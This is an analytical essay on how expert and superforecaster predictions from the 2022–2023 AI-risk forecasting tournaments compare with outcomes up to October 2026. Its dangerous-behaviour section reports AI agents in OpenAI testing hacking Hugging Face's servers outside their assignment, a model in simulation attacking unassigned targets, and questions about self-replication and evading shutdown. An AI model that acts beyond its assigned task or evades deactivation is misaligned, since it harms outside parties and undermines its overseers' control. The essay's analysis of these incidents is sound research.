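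### AI progress surprised both groups

Both groups forecast the AI questions badly. The table gives the probability each group had assigned to what happened, and the last column gives the Bayes factor in favour of the experts.

| Outcome | Experts | Superforecasters | Bayes factor |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gold-level performance at the International Mathematical Olympiad by 2025 | 8.6% | 2.3% | 3.7 |
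| Score reached on MATH | 21.4% | 9.3% | 2.3 |
| Score reached on Massive Multitask Language Understanding | 25% | 7.2% | 3.5 |
| Score reached on QuALITY | 43.5% | 20.1% | 2.2 |
| Average probability | 24.6% | 9.7% | |

AI systems reached the gold-medal standard at the Olympiad in July 2025, five years before the experts' median date and ten years before the superforecasters'. Based on this result alone, an observer previously undecided between the two groups should now put about 79% probability on the experts' view.

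Multiplying all four factors gives about 65, which would raise the same observer's probability to 98%, but only if the four results were independent. Unexpectedly fast progress in language models would have raised all four scores together, so the combined evidence is weaker than that.

Even a Bayes factor of 65 would be a reason to trust the experts about test scores, not about catastrophe. The experts and superforecasters also don't correspond to the concerned camp and the skeptics. Both groups were wrong, too. A forecaster who had given Olympiad gold by 2025 a 50% chance would now have a Bayes factor of nearly 6 over the experts and about 22 over the superforecasters.

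The climate questions suggest another reason for caution about the experts' advantage on AI, some of which may come from a general readiness to expect progress. Hydrogen made with renewable electricity cost $7.50 a kilogram in 2024, whereas the superforecasters' median forecast was $4.50 and the climate experts' was $3.50. Machines that capture carbon dioxide from the air removed 0.01 million tonnes that year, while the superforecasters had expected 0.32 million and the climate experts 0.60 million. Experts in both fields expected faster progress than the superforecasters did, which made them less wrong about AI, where progress was fast, but more wrong about climate. However, the experts in the two fields were different people.

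Other forecasters have made similar mistakes about benchmarks. *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* (2026) cites a 2021–2023 experiment by Jacob Steinhardt in which both AI experts and superforecasters underestimated progress on tests such as MATH. A researcher writing in a personal capacity on Open Philanthropy's website reported that participants in a Metaculus forecasting tournament had underestimated progress on benchmarks but overestimated growth in computing power, research publications and, to a lesser extent, economic indicators.

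FRI's participants, by contrast, were cautious about spending as well. According to *XPT forecasts on some Direct Approach model inputs*, the superforecasters' forecasts implied that spending on the largest training runs would grow by 6.4% to 11% a year, and the experts' forecasts implied 5.7% to 19.5%. The research organisation Epoch used a range of 34% to 91.4% in its model. The two groups were much closer to each other than either was to Epoch.

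More recent benchmark forecasts seem to have been more accurate. Epoch AI's *How well did forecasters predict 2025 AI progress* identifies one clear failure, on the cybersecurity test Cybench, where the median forecast was 20 percentage points too low. Some respondents had not extended the existing trend. Others had expected AI companies to avoid publishing high scores, because the scores would suggest that their models were good at cyberattacks.

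The next large group of tournament questions resolves in 2030. One is whether the philosopher Nick Bostrom will have affirmed by then that artificial general intelligence exists. The superforecasters gave this a 1% chance and the experts 9%, so a yes would favour the experts by nine to one, while a no would hardly matter. In their report on the 2023 study, Rosenberg and colleagues asked how far people should trust one side's forecast for 2100 if that side turns out to be mostly right about 2030. They left the question open, and *Artificial General Intelligence Forecasting and Scenario Analysis* still describes it as unsolved two years later.

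### Where the 2023 cruxes stand

The table shows where seven cruxes stood in early October 2026. The statuses are judgements based on the exact wording of the questions, not official resolutions. "Open" means that no known event has met the wording, and "disputed" means that a known event might have met it. A Bayes factor above 1 favours the concerned camp, and one below 1 favours the skeptics.

| Crux, resolving by about 2030 | Concerned median | Skeptic median | Bayes factor for a yes | Status |
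|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI forecasts better than a team of ten superforecasters | 33% | 19% | 1.7 | Likely yes |
| AI solves a famous mathematical problem | 10% | 20% | 0.5 | Disputed |
| AI reliably writes bug-free programs of over 10,000 lines | 65% | 70% | 0.9 | Open |
| The METR question (in-depth version) | 25% | 1% | 25 | Open |
| Developers try to disable an expensive AI after it seeks power | 30% | 5% | 6 | Disputed |
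| The US government requires testing before deployment | 80% | 10% | 8 | Open |
| US economic growth averages at least 4% from 2023 to 2030 | 25% | 10% | 2.5 | Open, yes unlikely |

#### Forecasting, mathematics and programming

The forecasting question is the closest to a clear yes. In 2030, an AI system and a team of ten superforecasters would answer the same 100 questions. Half would be about things with a long historical record, such as the price of oil, and half about things without one, such as a close mayoral election in a small town. The answer is yes if the AI is more accurate than the team's median forecast.

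In July 2026, FRI announced that AI agents had probably reached parity with skilled human forecasters on ForecastBench, its test for forecasting systems. Telling the Future's *Tetlock Among the Machines* (2026) explains that parity means the difference between the two is too small to detect statistically. On 5 September an AI won the seasonal Metaculus Cup for the first time, and other AIs came second and fifth, according to Hindustan Times' *Artificial intelligence now beats some of the best human forecasters*.

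For a yes, the AI has to do better than the team, not just match it. The evidence also comes mostly from short horizons. Good Judgment's *What ForecastBench Doesn’t Measure (Yet)* notes that only a fraction of the test's questions have resolved, and that these lean towards the nearest dates and towards questions drawn from datasets. Good Judgment sells superforecasters' work and so has an interest in the answer. But *Telling the Future*, whose author works with an AI forecasting company, also describes the recent tournaments as closer to exhibition matches than to strict tests. With more than three years left for AI to improve, a yes still looks likely.

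AI systems may be worse at conditional forecasting, the task FRI set its participants in 2023, than at ordinary forecasting. They did significantly worse on conditional questions than on ordinary ones when FRI tested them, about a year before Astral Codex Ten's *The AI Forecasting Agenda* appeared. Specialists who spoke to the blog's author thought AI was still behind the best superforecasters on conditional questions, and would not guess whether it was better than an average intelligent person.

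The mathematics question requires an AI system to be responsible for solving the Collatz conjecture, one of the remaining Hilbert problems or one of the remaining Millennium Prize problems. A panel of Open Philanthropy researchers would decide whether the key pieces of the solution came from prompts to an AI. Models can now solve important open problems, as Telling the Future notes, but most open problems are not on this list. One possible exception is a result that OpenAI claimed in September 2026 on the Navier–Stokes equations, which describe the motion of fluids and are the subject of a Millennium Prize problem. If the result settles that problem as officially stated, and mathematicians accept the proof, the question should resolve yes.

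A yes would be striking evidence of AI's ability, but it would favour the skeptics' forecast, because they thought a yes twice as likely as the concerned group did. It would also change few long-run forecasts.

The programming question is hard to satisfy because of the words "reliably" and "bug-free". Suppose an AI writes a program in 100 blocks of 100 lines, and each block has a 99% chance of containing no bugs. If errors in different blocks are independent, the whole program has only a 37% chance of being bug-free. Raising that to 90% would require a chance of about 99.9% for each block. FRI's expert panel expected the best systems at the end of 2026 to complete tasks of about three and a half hours with 80% reliability, and writing a 10,000-line program would take most people far longer than that. The question is still open, but the camps' forecasts were so close that neither answer will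 do much to distinguish them.

#### Dangerous behaviour

The METR question matters more because both camps expected to learn something from it. Its first requirement is that models can devise effective strategies for replicating, meaning detailed plans that they could carry out without direct human help. This is a weaker requirement than the usual summary, "AI that can copy itself", suggests. For the answer to be yes, the testers must also conclude that the models can acquire resources and evade deactivation.

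In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing on cybersecurity tasks broke into the servers of Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models. METR investigated and reported in August that about 700 agents had taken part. Harford (2026), in *The problem with P(doom)*, suggests that the attack may help explain why warnings from people in the industry about human extinction have lately attracted so much attention. In September, the UK AI Security Institute reported that, in a simulation, an unreleased OpenAI model with some safeguards switched off sometimes attacked targets outside its assignment.

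Both findings are alarming and bear on whether models will act outside their instructions, but neither is a conclusion that leading models have all three abilities. The Hugging Face attack showed that agents could break into a real company's systems, a possible way to acquire resources, but not that they could evade a determined attempt to shut them down. On this evidence, the question's condition has not been met. Still, the incident makes the skeptics' median forecast of 1% harder to defend, because more than four years remain for someone to reach such a conclusion.

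The same incident may already have settled another crux, which is whether developers will try to disable or destroy an AI of their own that cost at least $10 million after it shows at least one of the listed power-seeking behaviours, such as hacking autonomously. OpenAI moved to contain the agents after it found that they had probably carried out the attack, and the models behind them almost certainly cost more than $10 million.

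One could answer no for two reasons. Stopping some agents while keeping the underlying model may not count as disabling the AI system. The agents were also taking a hacking test when they attacked, so someone has to decide whether attacking Hugging Face, an outside company, was autonomous or an excessive way of doing the assigned task. The second reason seems weaker to the extent that nobody had asked them to attack Hugging Face.

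A yes answer would favour the concerned camp by six to one, though the median participant in each camp expected to learn very little from it.

The disputed and likely questions also show why counting correct predictions would be misleading. If the forecasting, mathematics and shutdown questions all resolved yes, the first two would nearly cancel each other, because one slightly favours the concerned camp and the other favours the skeptics. Almost all the evidence about which camp forecast better would then come from the shutdown question, which depends on what "disable" means.

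#### Regulation and growth

The question on required testing covers a regulation that requires "testing of AI systems before they are deployed", without specifying which systems. In 2023, American regulators already required evidence of safety for some medical devices that use AI, so on the most literal reading the answer was arguably yes before anyone forecast it. Participants presumably had in mind a rule for AI systems in general, or at least for the most capable ones.

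The federal government so far has no general rule requiring such tests. In June 2026 it suspended foreign nationals' access to two Anthropic models, but that restricted who could use them and did not require testing. The concerned group gave such a rule an 80% chance by the end of the decade. It may still come, but a good part of the period has passed. If the decade ends without a rule, the result would favour the skeptics by 4.5 to one.

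The growth question is the easiest to work out. The American economy grew by a little under 3% in both 2023 and 2024. If growth averages 2.5% a year from 2024 to 2026, it will have to average about 5.1% from 2027 to 2030 for the average over all seven years to reach 4%. The answer would be yes only if growth accelerated sharply soon and stayed high.

### Whether the forecasters have changed their minds

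The participants forecast how future events would affect their views, so the best check would be to ask them again. But according to the Forecasting Research Institute's *Results from the Existential Risk Persuasion Tournament*, tournament participants last changed their forecasts on 31 October 2022.

FRI appears not to have published a full repeat of the long-run forecasts by either the tournament's participants or the 22 people in the 2023 study, so there is no direct evidence of whether the Olympiad result, or anything else that surprised the forecasters, made them more worried about 2100. The closest evidence comes from two superforecasters in the conditional trees project who roughly quadrupled their extinction forecasts between July 2023 and the first half of 2024. But this is a very small sample, and they made the change at least a year before AI reached the gold standard at the Olympiad.

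A pilot study by METR (2025) gives a better idea of which results might change people's forecasts. Experts and superforecasters estimated the chance of a threefold acceleration in AI progress, measured by effective compute (computing power adjusted for better algorithms). If AI outperformed human researchers on open-ended projects lasting a month, the experts' median would be 20.5% and the superforecasters' 18%. Both figures are higher than the groups' starting forecasts, and the gap between them is smaller. But both groups thought they would learn little from AI beating people at day-long research tasks, since many already expected this by 2027.

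This may help explain why impressive results have so little effect on the dispute. A forecaster learns from a result only to the extent that it was unexpected, and people who adjust their expectations as AI improves will find each new record less surprising. However, the study measured predicted changes, and it was about the speed of AI progress rather than the risk of catastrophe.

The panel described in the Forecasting Research Institute's (FRI's) *Introducing LEAP* should eventually show whether its members become more or less worried after a surprise. It can't show what the 2022 and 2023 participants would say now unless FRI identifies which of them also joined the panel.

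Tetlock is also involved in the Automatic AI Risks Outlook, a project, which Harford describes, where AI systems replace the human forecasters. They forecast harms caused by AI, ranging from the loss of a thousand lives or a billion pounds to the death of a tenth of the world's population. People can observe the smaller losses, and how often they happen may be evidence about the larger ones. The AI forecasters put the chance of AI killing about a billion people at less than 0.5% by 2030 and less than 5% by 2050. Those limits are too loose to settle the older disagreement. In the tournament, superforecasters gave an AI-caused catastrophe by 2050 a 0.73% chance and AI experts gave it 5%, so the AI forecast for 2050 could match the superforecasters' or be almost as high as the experts'.

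The median skeptic expected to learn most from whether the tournament's superforecasters would become much more worried by 2030. To resolve this crux, FRI will have to survey them again that year.
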